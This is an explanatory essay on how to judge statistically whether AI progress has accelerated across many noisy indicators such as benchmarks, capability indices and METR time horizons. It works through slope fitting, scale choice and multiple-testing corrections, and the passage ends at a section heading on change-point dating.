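# Judging whether AI progress has sped up when many indicators are watched at once

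## What the indicators measure and what would count as acceleration

No single quantity measures AI progress, so researchers track many indicators at once, including test scores, indices that combine those scores, estimates of the longest tasks a system can finish, company revenue, and engineers' output. These indicators are noisy and cover different periods, and at any given moment some will be rising faster than before. Judging whether AI progress as a whole has sped up is therefore partly a statistical problem.

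The three main AI developers each have safety commitments with a threshold that refers to faster AI progress, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. Another developer's is five times the trend for at least three months. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval (a range built to capture the true value 95 times in 100) of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9,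 and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Both ranges include two, the multiple in Anthropic's threshold. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said only that it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold.

### The indicators

A benchmark is a set of problems with a scoring rule. People usually track progress on it through its frontier series, the best score any model has reached up to each date. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GSM8K had almost no room left to register improvement, and OTIS Mock AIME had barely begun to register any. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*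 (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test cannot separate a very good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%. Such a benchmark is called saturated, a term also used in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). Epoch finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to show a long trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. An autumn 2025 snapshot included 39 benchmarks and 147 models.

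Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which first appeared in its report on Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). The AECI uses the same method as the ECI, but it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that report. Few models link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI and ECI values are not comparable point for point.

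METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has more tangible units. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and looks for the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original fit as

log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(human time),

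where METR estimates both α and β separately for each model. Success is a coin-flip when the right side equals zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. GPT-4's comes out at about 4 minutes. The figure describes the difficulty of tasks in human working time; as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses, it is not how long a model can work unattended.

The time horizon has also become hard to measure for the most capable models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the task suite contains few very long tasks and the model solved most of what was there. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were warning that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

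Some indicators, such as company revenue, involve no test. Revenue tracks what customers will pay for, which depends on prices and marketing as well as on what the models can do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's investigators at Anthropic also looked at training compute, staffing and employee surveys. Researcher productivity is perhaps the most direct of these indicators and the hardest to measure. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a METR research note, Kwa (2026) argued from standard economic models that eight times the code still implies more than twice the research output per person. That result assumes the new code is as good and as concise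 as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

### Slope, jump and scale

Acceleration here means a lasting rise in the slope of an indicator on a stated scale. Suppose an indicator y follows the line y = a + b·t until a break date t₀, and afterwards

y = a + b·t + J + c·(t − t₀).

If c is positive, the indicator has accelerated, and the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. If J is positive and c is zero, the indicator jumped once and then resumed its old slope. The two cases look alike just after the break, because both put recent points above the old line. But a jump worth six months of progress leaves the indicator permanently six months ahead of the old trend, while a doubled slope puts it another year ahead each year.

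A one-off jump and a faster trend can occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) brought both on three of four indicators, with the trend becoming two to three times as steep. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether Claude Mythos Preview's high score was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from public models alone is consistent with a jump at Mythos and no change in slope, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's assessment rule this out. That argument depends on data from a handful of models that outsiders cannot test.

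The words "on a stated scale" matter because changing the scale can create or remove a bend. The table shows two imaginary indicators over three years. One is a time horizon that doubles every six months. The other is a benchmark score for a model family whose capability rises by one unit every six months. The score is calculated with the formula that Epoch fits, score = σ(α[C − D]), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness (here 1), and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1.

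| Month | Horizon (hours) | Rise | log₂ of horizon | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 30 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 36 | 64 | 32 | 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

Plotted in hours, the horizon curves upward, but on a log scale it rises in a straight line, one unit per row. This is steady exponential growth, which people often mistake for acceleration. On a log scale, progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports METR figures that give a doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023, which is a real steepening on that scale. The score column speeds up and then slows down even though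 the underlying ability rises at a constant pace, so an analyst would report an acceleration from the first four rows alone and a slowdown from the last four.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no single scale for capability is simply correct. If capability grew in proportion to hours of time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. A log scale avoids this problem but isn't clearly right either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As models cross the 2-to-30-minute range, their time horizons could double several times in quick succession with only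 a modest gain in ability.

Lewis objects that the distances between ECI scores come from the assumed S-curve. Shifting or stretching the scale, as Epoch did when it changed GPT-5's score from 2.7 to 150, leaves the ratio of two slopes unchanged, but a nonlinear rescaling does not. Lewis's objection seems right, though limited, and it implies that a claim of acceleration means little without a stated scale.

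### A slope fitted to ten releases

Even on an agreed scale, the points scatter. According to Epoch AI's autumn 2025 snapshot, ten models set a new record on the ECI from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. The table uses the best result for any model with several settings.

| Model | Years after GPT-4 | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 125.7 | 1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.96 | 126.7 | 5% |
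| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.07 | 127.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.17 | 128.4 | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.27 | 130.0 | 7% |
| o1-mini | 1.50 | 136.8 | 47% |
| o1 | 1.76 | 140.8 | 73% |
| o3 | 2.09 | 144.3 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.23 | 146.2 | – |
| GPT-5 | 2.40 | 150.0 | 87% |

The best-fitting line has slope Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and the ECI scores. This gives 54.0/4.62, or 11.7 points a year. The standard error is the typical amount by which the slope would have differed with slightly different luck in the testing or the timing of releases. It equals s/√Σ(t − t̄)², where s = √(Σe²/(n − 2)) measures the scatter around the line and e is the gap between each score and the line. Here s is 3.8 points and the standard error is 1.8 points a year.

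That result shows only that the ECI was rising, which nobody doubted. To test for acceleration, the analyst starts from a null hypothesis, a claim of no effect that the data might contradict. Here the null hypothesis is that the slope was the same throughout. Suppose the analyst had decided in advance to compare the first five models with the last five. The slopes are 2.6 and 13.8 points a year, a ratio of 5.3, and the difference of 11.2 has a standard error of 1.6. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the slope had not changed. With this much scatter, it is about 0.0002. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

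Most of this seemingly overwhelming evidence depends on one model, GPT-4. It came almost a year before the next record, so its score largely determines the early slope. Without GPT-4, the early slope is 10.4, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the p-value rises to 0.13. The remaining data look more like a one-off jump, with o1-mini nearly five points above the line through the four models before it. GPT-4's score is also open to question. Epoch's snapshot has the June 2023 version at 122.2, 3.5 points below the March version, and using the June version instead gives a ratio of 1.9. A p-value measures how surprising the data are under the null hypothesis and its assumptions about noise, so it doesn't show whether the result depends on a single point.

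A p-value of 0.13 does not show that the slope stayed the same, either. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a change of a given size when the change is real. With the nine remaining models, the measured difference would have to exceed about 5.6 points a year to reach significance. If the true slope had risen from 10 to 15 points a year, a large acceleration, the test would have detected it a little under half the time. Longer series and more models increase power. Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months in simulated data, but those data had a single clean break, which real progress may not have. Epoch AI found no acceleration on only one of its four indicators, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML. That index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and Epoch cautions that low power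 could explain the result.

The last column of the table uses correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two lists rise and fall together. Across the nine models with both scores, the ECI and OTIS Mock AIME correlate at 0.98, partly because OTIS is one of the ECI's ingredients and partly because both rose over time, as almost any two measures of AI ability did. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a separate capability measure whose rankings correlate with the ECI's at 0.93 across 504 models, and remarks that almost any competent measure would pass such a check. The correlation between indicators' departures from trend is more useful for judging acceleration. Both scores jumped when o1-mini arrived, so an analyst who counted two accelerations would have counted the same model twice.

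Testing dozens of indicators, each with several possible dates and scales, creates many chances to find a small p-value where nothing has changed. When several indicators do steepen at once, it is hard to combine them into one judgment because the same few releases may be moving them all.

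## False alarms when many indicators are tested

Suppose an analyst tests m indicators and declares an acceleration wherever the p-value is no larger than α, usually 0.05. For an indicator whose slope has not changed, the test avoids a false alarm with probability 1 − α. If no slope has changed, and the tests are independent (the result of one carries no information about another), all m tests avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, derives the chance of at least one false alarm this way:

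1 − (1 − α)^m.

If no indicator has sped up and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten, 64% for 20 and 87% for 40. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) gives 99.4% for 100 tests. The expected number of false alarms is the number of tests multiplied by the significance level, which is one for 20 tests and two for 40.

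Statisticians call the set of tests a family, and the probability of at least one false alarm in it the family-wise error rate. The percentages above assume that no indicator has accelerated (the global null hypothesis) and that the tests are independent. Positive correlation between the tests usually lowers these percentages. Twenty exact copies of one indicator would all give the same p-value, so the chance of any false alarm would be 5%, the same as for a single test. AI benchmarks fall somewhere between independence and exact duplication, because the same few releases set records on many of them at once.

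### Controlling the chance of any false alarm

The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with α/m instead of α. Pawitan and Sjölander prove that this keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. Suppose m₀ of the m indicators have not accelerated. Each of these has at most an α/m chance of a false alarm. The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most m₀ × α/m, which is at most α. The proof does not require the tests to be independent, and it holds however many indicators have accelerated. If the tests are independent, the analyst can use the Dunn–Šidák threshold, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), but it is only slightly looser. For ten tests at α = 0.05, it is 0.0051 instead of 0.0050.

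Take ten invented indicators with these p-values:

0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.031, 0.042, 0.060, 0.21, 0.47, 0.74.

Six are below 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, and only the first passes.

Holm's method, published in 1979, has the same guarantee and never declares fewer accelerations. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. When the procedure reaches its first unchanged indicator, only indicators that really accelerated can have come before it, so at least m₀ indicators remain and the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the m₀ unchanged indicators to have a p-value below α/m₀, which has probability at most α. In the example, 0.001 passes at 0.005, but 0.008 fails at 0.05/9 = 0.0056, so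 Holm's method also declares one acceleration.

Both methods greatly reduce a test's power to detect a real acceleration. The earlier test on nine ECI records had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 points a year. If it were one of ten tests with a Bonferroni correction, the measured rise would have to exceed about 11 points a year, instead of 5.6, to count as significant, and the chance of detection would fall to roughly one in ten.

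### Controlling the share of false alarms

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) argued that researchers often don't need such a strict guarantee. When doctors compare a new treatment with an old one on many outcomes, a mistake about one outcome need not make the overall conclusion wrong. The paper proposed controlling the expected share of mistakes among the results declared significant. If R is the number of indicators declared to have accelerated and V is the number of those that have not actually accelerated, the false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, with V/R counted as zero when R is zero.

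Under the global null hypothesis every declared acceleration is false, so V/R is either 0 or 1 and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some accelerations are real, the false discovery rate is no higher than the family-wise error rate and usually lower, which leaves room for a more powerful method. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
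2. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kα/m.
3. Declare an acceleration for the k smallest p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | 10 × p-value ÷ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 6.2% |
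| 6 | 0.042 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 7.0% |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 8.6% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 26% |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 74% |

The fourth p-value is the largest that meets the threshold for its rank, so the first four indicators count as accelerations. An indicator can pass even if it misses the threshold for its own rank. If the third p-value had been 0.018, above its threshold of 0.015, the third indicator would still have passed because the fourth did.

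The last column explains the thresholds. If the analyst declared an acceleration for every p-value up to some cutoff c, at most 10c false alarms would be expected among ten tests. Dividing 10c by the number of accelerations declared gives a rough upper estimate of the share that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure picks the highest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below a chosen level α. With α at 10%, it would declare seven accelerations, including the one with a p-value of 0.060, which fails an ordinary uncorrected test at 5%. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020) gives 5%, 10% and 20% as typical choices of α.

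Benjamini and Hochberg's own proof is by induction, but Fithian and Lei set out a shorter one. Take one indicator that has not accelerated, replace its p-value with zero, and run the procedure. Call the number of accelerations it then declares R⁰. This number depends only on the other p-values. With the real p-value put back, the indicator passes exactly when that p-value is at most αR⁰/m, and if it passes, the procedure declares R⁰ accelerations in total. (In the example, setting 0.031 to zero gives R⁰ = 5 and a threshold of 0.025, so 0.031 fails. Setting 0.019 to zero gives R⁰ = 4 and a threshold of 0.020, so 0.019 passes.) If the tests are independent, the unchanged indicator passes with probability at most αR⁰/m, and when it does it adds 1/R⁰ to the share of false alarms. Its expected contribution is at most

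(αR⁰/m) × (1/R⁰) = α/m.

Adding up over the m₀ unchanged indicators gives a false discovery rate of at most αm₀/m, which is no more than α.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can detect many more real effects than Bonferroni. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, where all 32 tested effects were real, their procedure detected 65% of them and Bonferroni detected 42%. When two of four tested effects were real, their procedure detected 70% of the real ones and Bonferroni detected 62%.

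### When the indicators move together

That proof uses independence to calculate how often the unchanged indicator passes, given all the other p-values. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the procedure still works under a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, learning that an unchanged indicator has a large p-value must never make large p-values for the other indicators less likely. *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (2008) states the condition exactly. Let D be any set of possible p-value lists such that raising p-values in a list never takes it out of D. For each unchanged indicator, the probability that the full list falls in D, given that this indicator's p-value is u, must not decrease as u increases.

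Fithian and Lei note that one-sided tests meet the condition if their test statistics are jointly normal and no two are negatively correlated. A set of benchmarks that rise and fall together would probably qualify, provided the analyst tests only whether each slope has risen. If the analyst tests whether each slope has changed in either direction, any correlation breaks the condition. A single negative correlation breaks it even for one-sided tests, and negative correlations can easily arise. For example, measuring each indicator against the average of all of them tends to produce negative correlations, because gains relative to an average must sum to zero.

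The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows for any form of dependence between indicators by running the same procedure with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This sum comes from the worst case for a single unchanged indicator, in which the number of accelerations declared is always just large enough for that indicator to pass. If its p-value falls between (r − 1)α/m and rα/m, which has probability α/m, the procedure declares r accelerations and the indicator makes up 1/r of them. The indicator therefore adds (α/m) × (1/r) to the expected share of declared accelerations that are false. Adding these contributions for r = 1 up to m gives α/m times the sum.

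The sum is 2.93 for ten tests and 4.28 for 40. With ten tests, the Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds are 0.0017, 0.0034, 0.0051 and so on up to 0.0171, and only 0.001 passes in the example. The first threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's, which matters for short lists of indicators. If the smallest p-value had been 0.003, Bonferroni and Holm would have declared one acceleration and Benjamini–Yekutieli none. Bonferroni and Holm are also valid under any dependence between tests, and any method that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the false discovery rate. An analyst who has ten indicators and is unsure how they are correlated may therefore do better with Holm.

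Many researchers use the uncorrected Benjamini–Hochberg procedure anyway. Fithian and Lei call this "off-label" use and attribute it partly to a widespread belief that the procedure is more often too strict than too lenient under the dependence found in practice. They offer a version that adjusts each indicator's threshold when the analyst knows the correlations. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves a guarantee for negatively dependent tests without the full Benjamini–Yekutieli penalty, and describes this result as a first step with room for tighter bounds.

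Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms over many imagined repetitions of the whole study. We can observe only one. In an extreme case, 20 indicators are exact copies of one that hasn't accelerated. They all have the same p-value, so the procedure declares nothing 95% of the time and 20 false accelerations the other 5%. With 20 independent indicators that haven't accelerated, the chance of any false alarm is also 5%, but when one occurs it is usually the only one. The false discovery rate is 5% in both cases.

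Results from real data can be almost as bad. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the group labels in biological datasets, so that any difference between groups was due to chance. One set of trials used about 65 measurements of metabolites (small molecules in the body), which is closer to the size of a collection of AI benchmarks than to the tens of thousands of measurements common in genetics. With Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, about 96% of 10,000 shuffled datasets had no significant results, but in some of the rest, as many as 85% of the measurements came out significant. A reader who saw only one of those datasets would have concluded that so many findings could not all be false.

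The risk of many false alarms depends most on whether a common influence affects all the tests. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, simulated 22,283 tests, a tenth of which had real effects, with the false discovery rate held to 10%. When correlations were confined to separate blocks of 100 tests, the actual share of false alarms among the flagged results usually stayed near the target, even with a correlation of 0.5 inside each block. When all the tests shared three underlying factors, estimated from a muscular dystrophy dataset, the average share stayed under 10%, but the actual share was occasionally far higher. The problem is worst when few of the tested effects are real.

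Beyond a certain number, adding more correlated tests does little to steady the share of alarms that are false. *On the false discovery proportion convergence under Gaussian equi-correlation* (2010) shows that, for m tests with the same small correlation ρ between every pair, the typical gap between this share and its average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m or √ρ, whichever is larger. At ρ = 0.05, adding tests beyond about 20 would do little to narrow the gap.

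AI benchmarks look more like the case with shared factors, since a single strong release can steepen the trends in many of them at once. Kluger and Owen suggest estimating the common factors and removing them before testing. That would help show which benchmarks have sped up more than others. It would be the wrong step for judging whether AI progress as a whole has accelerated, because a general acceleration is itself a common factor and would be removed too.

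Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, describe a stricter target called false discovery exceedance, the probability that the share of alarms that are false ever passes a stated limit. They recommend it when there are few tests or the tests are strongly correlated, and both conditions hold for AI benchmarks.

### Which tests belong to the family

All these corrections depend on m, the number of indicators tested, which the data do not determine. If the analyst with the ten p-values had dropped the three flattest indicators without saying so and reported seven, Benjamini–Hochberg would declare six accelerations instead of four. If the analyst had also tested an eleventh series that showed nothing and left it out of the write-up, counting it would reduce the four accelerations to three. Counting three such series would leave one, and if more than 50 series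 had been examined in total, none would remain.

Adding tests of indicators that have clearly accelerated loosens the thresholds for the rest of the family. If the analyst added ten near-copies of one such benchmark, each with a p-value below 0.0001, the indicator with a p-value of 0.031 would also pass. This can't happen with the Bonferroni correction, because extra tests can only make it stricter.

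The narrowest choice of family is the set of indicators that the analyst reports. It's also the hardest to defend, because analysts tend to report the series that show something. Pawitan and Sjölander point out that, under this rule, researchers could avoid correction by splitting their results into separate papers. In their example, a cancer drug trial compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for a measure of everyday functioning called the Karnofsky index, and Bonferroni correction raised it to 0.07. If another research group asked for the data on that index alone, it would run one test, need no correction and be able to declare the drug effective. But the correction would apply again if the first group had chosen whom to contact after seeing which result was best.

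A broader family contains every series the analyst examined, including those dropped after a look at a plot, but nobody may have kept count of them. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, warns that if a researcher planned no specific tests, the number of potential tests may be impossible to determine, and correcting only for those formally run gives a false sense of security. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) argues that even corrected p-values are too small, because researchers have so much freedom in choosing the error rate, the tests and the method.

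The broadest set of indicators to count is every published benchmark, because selection can happen across the whole field. Pawitan and Sjölander imagine 100 research groups, each testing a different gene that has no effect. About five get a significant result, and those five are the most likely to be published. The same could happen, without anyone doing anything wrong, if 100 people each plotted a different AI benchmark and only those who saw a bend posted their charts.

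Critics of correction argue that if the family of tests can grow to include a whole career or a whole journal, any choice of family is arbitrary. Frane answers that the choice is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", much like the choice of a sample size, and recommends a middle course between counting every test together and treating each one alone.

Rubin's sharper rule is that the claim determines which tests belong to the family. If one significant result among 20 tests would be enough for the analyst to say that AI progress has accelerated, that claim needs correcting for all 20 tests. If the analyst instead makes 20 separate claims, each about one named benchmark, each claim has a 5% chance of being a false alarm when nothing has changed, regardless of the other 19 tests.

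Rubin's arithmetic is correct, but the rule protects readers only if they see all 20 results. If an analyst runs 20 tests and publishes the best one, it looks like a claim about a single benchmark, but any of the 20 could have produced the headline. The chance of a false headline is therefore 64% if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. A sensible family of tests includes every indicator the analyst would have reported if it had steepened, whether or not it was reported or plotted. Charts with no bend rarely spread online, so someone who sees a chart because it spread widely has to consider a larger family.

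A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can still work out how many it would take to overturn the result. Under a Bonferroni correction, a result with p-value p stays significant at level α for up to α/p tests. At α = 0.05, the p-value of 0.001 stays significant for up to 50 tests, which covers the 39 benchmarks in Epoch AI's autumn 2025 snapshot but not the hundreds behind Anthropic's index.

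Naming the main indicator in advance removes much of the difficulty. Pawitan and Sjölander say that if the cancer researchers had declared the Karnofsky index their primary measure before seeing the data, its p-value of 0.007 would have needed no correction. In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration expects researchers running drug trials to specify their corrections beforehand or explain why none is needed. However, Frane finds no scientific basis for the common advice that planned tests need no correction. Testing ten indicators still gives ten chances of a false alarm, even if all ten were named in advance.

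### The case against correcting

The best-known objection to correcting for multiple comparisons comes from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Rothman argued that any correction that reduces false alarms also hides some real effects. He also rejected the assumption that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, which he called the universal null hypothesis. In his view, scientists presume that nature follows regular laws, so they should treat an unusual result as a lead to pursue, even though some leads will turn out to be wrong.

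Frane replies that correction doesn't require anyone to believe that everything is chance. Bonferroni's guarantee holds even when most of the effects are real, and without correction, just two unchanged indicators nearly double the chance of a false alarm from the nominal 5%. Frane also argues that a Bonferroni-corrected result shows which indicator has changed, not only that something in the family has. To reduce missed findings, Frane recommends a larger sample. That is difficult here because analysts cannot increase the number of frontier releases, though they can test more of the existing models or wait for new ones.

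Pawitan and Sjölander take a middle position, arguing that the right balance between false alarms and missed effects depends on how much harm each does. Geneticists spent years studying links between single genes and diseases, most of which failed to replicate. When they became able to test millions of genetic variants at once, they accepted a significance threshold of 0.00000005, based on the Bonferroni correction, with little dissent. A company deciding whether to look into a possible acceleration can tolerate more false alarms than one deciding whether to announce that it has crossed a safety threshold.

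Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to the framework because they rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero. They worry less about rejecting a true null hypothesis than about getting the sign of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size. They recommend a multilevel model instead of a correction. The model treats the separate effects as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data. It pulls each estimate towards the group average, and the noisiest estimates most strongly.

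Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with eight experiments, each in a different school, on coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The raw estimates of the benefit ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. This method, called partial pooling, narrowed the range to between 5 and 11 points. They then simulated 1,000 similar studies in which the schools' true effects differed only modestly, and compared every pair of schools. Without pooling, at least one comparison was significant in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant comparisons had the right sign. With pooling, the figures were 5% and 89%.

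Applied to AI, the model would estimate a change of slope for each benchmark and pull the extreme estimates towards the average. If a benchmark's slope appeared to quadruple based on five data points, its estimate would end up close to the rest. These estimates are more informative than a list of passes and failures. The model assumes that, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one indicator to accelerate more than another, or has built those reasons into the model. Gelman and colleagues concede that this assumption is harder to satisfy when the outcomes measure different things, as revenue and a mathematics benchmark do. Simple pooling also doesn't help with noise that all the indicators share, because that noise shifts the group average too.

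Gelman and colleagues also accept that correction suits cases where the null hypothesis is close to true. A published study had reported, with a p-value of 0.015, that very attractive parents have more daughters. They counted 20 comparisons that its author could have made, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025, and the result misses it. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI acceleration depends on the claim being tested. No slope stays exactly constant, so the global null hypothesis is surely false if taken literally. But well-informed people do believe that no slope changed much around a given date, and they could be right. A correction is reasonable for testing that claim, ideally alongside an estimate of the size of the change.

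### Benchmarks that keep arriving

The methods so far need all the p-values at once, but old AI benchmarks saturate within a few years and developers keep publishing new ones. Rerunning Benjamini–Hochberg each time would keep changing earlier results, as in the example, where adding the eleventh, flat series made the result with p = 0.019 no longer significant. Testing each new benchmark at 5% without correction is no better, even if the tests are independent. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) describes researchers testing new hypotheses over time "without central control". If the number of true effects is limited, the false discoveries eventually outnumber the true ones. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) likewise notes that such testing does not control the number of false discoveries.

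Online methods decide on each test as it comes, without knowing how many will follow. The simplest, alpha-spending, divides α among all future tests so that the thresholds never add up to more than α. This controls the family-wise error rate, but the thresholds must shrink towards zero if the tests continue indefinitely. Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, replenishes the budget after each discovery. A test with threshold φ/(1 + φ) reduces the budget by φ, and a discovery restores φ and adds a further α. The budget can be replenished because each discovery increases R, so the expected number of false alarms V can also grow without raising their share.

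Suppose the analyst starts with a budget of 0.05 and stakes half of what is left on each test. Three benchmarks arrive with p-values of 0.21, 0.008 and 0.031. The first fails at a threshold of 0.024, which leaves a budget of 0.025. The second passes at a threshold of 0.012, which raises the budget to 0.075. The third passes at a threshold of 0.036. If the same benchmarks arrive in the order 0.031, 0.21, 0.008, the thresholds are 0.024, 0.012 and 0.006, and none passes.

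This dependence on order is a drawback. Robertson and colleagues describe how a long run of failures can use up the budget until only an overwhelming result could pass, a condition known as alpha-death. After a run of successes, weak results can pass because the thresholds have become lenient, which they call piggybacking.

Newer methods use the budget more efficiently. LORD++ is the closest online counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg. SAFFRON also estimates how many of the effects are real, and ADDIS does this and discards the largest p-values. These methods work best when there are many tests. Robertson and colleagues applied them to 172,328 tests from a mouse genetics database, where LORD++ made 8,517 discoveries and alpha-spending made 795. They then applied the methods to seven treatments in a long-running prostate cancer trial, allowing for up to 20 treatments in all. The p-values were,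 in order, 0.450, 0.006, 0.022, 0.847, 0.130, 0.001 and 0.266. SAFFRON declared two treatments effective, as did Benjamini–Hochberg, which used all seven p-values at once. Alpha-spending and ADDIS declared one each, and LORD++ declared none. A monitor of AI benchmarks that adds perhaps a dozen a year is much closer in scale to the cancer trial than to the mouse database. It might lose little by setting an upper limit on the number of tests and dividing α equally among them.

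New benchmark results often come in groups because developers publish many scores with each release. Robertson and colleagues describe batch versions of these methods that apply Benjamini–Hochberg within each group and carry the budget forward to the next group. The standard guarantees for the false discovery rate assume independent p-values, but LORD++ still kept the rate within its target in simulations with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5. SAFFRON sometimes exceeded the target when the tests were two-sided.

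A separate difficulty is that each benchmark's data keep growing. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a scientist who obtains a p-value of 0.036 from 100 observations but would have collected another 100 if the first result had not been significant. After correcting for that second chance, the result is no longer significant at 5%. An analyst who intends to rerun a test for acceleration after every new model until the result is significant has many more than two chances. Robertson and colleagues recommend anytime-valid p-values for this situation. These remain valid whenever the analyst stops, and an online method can use them as inputs.

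## Searching for the date of a change

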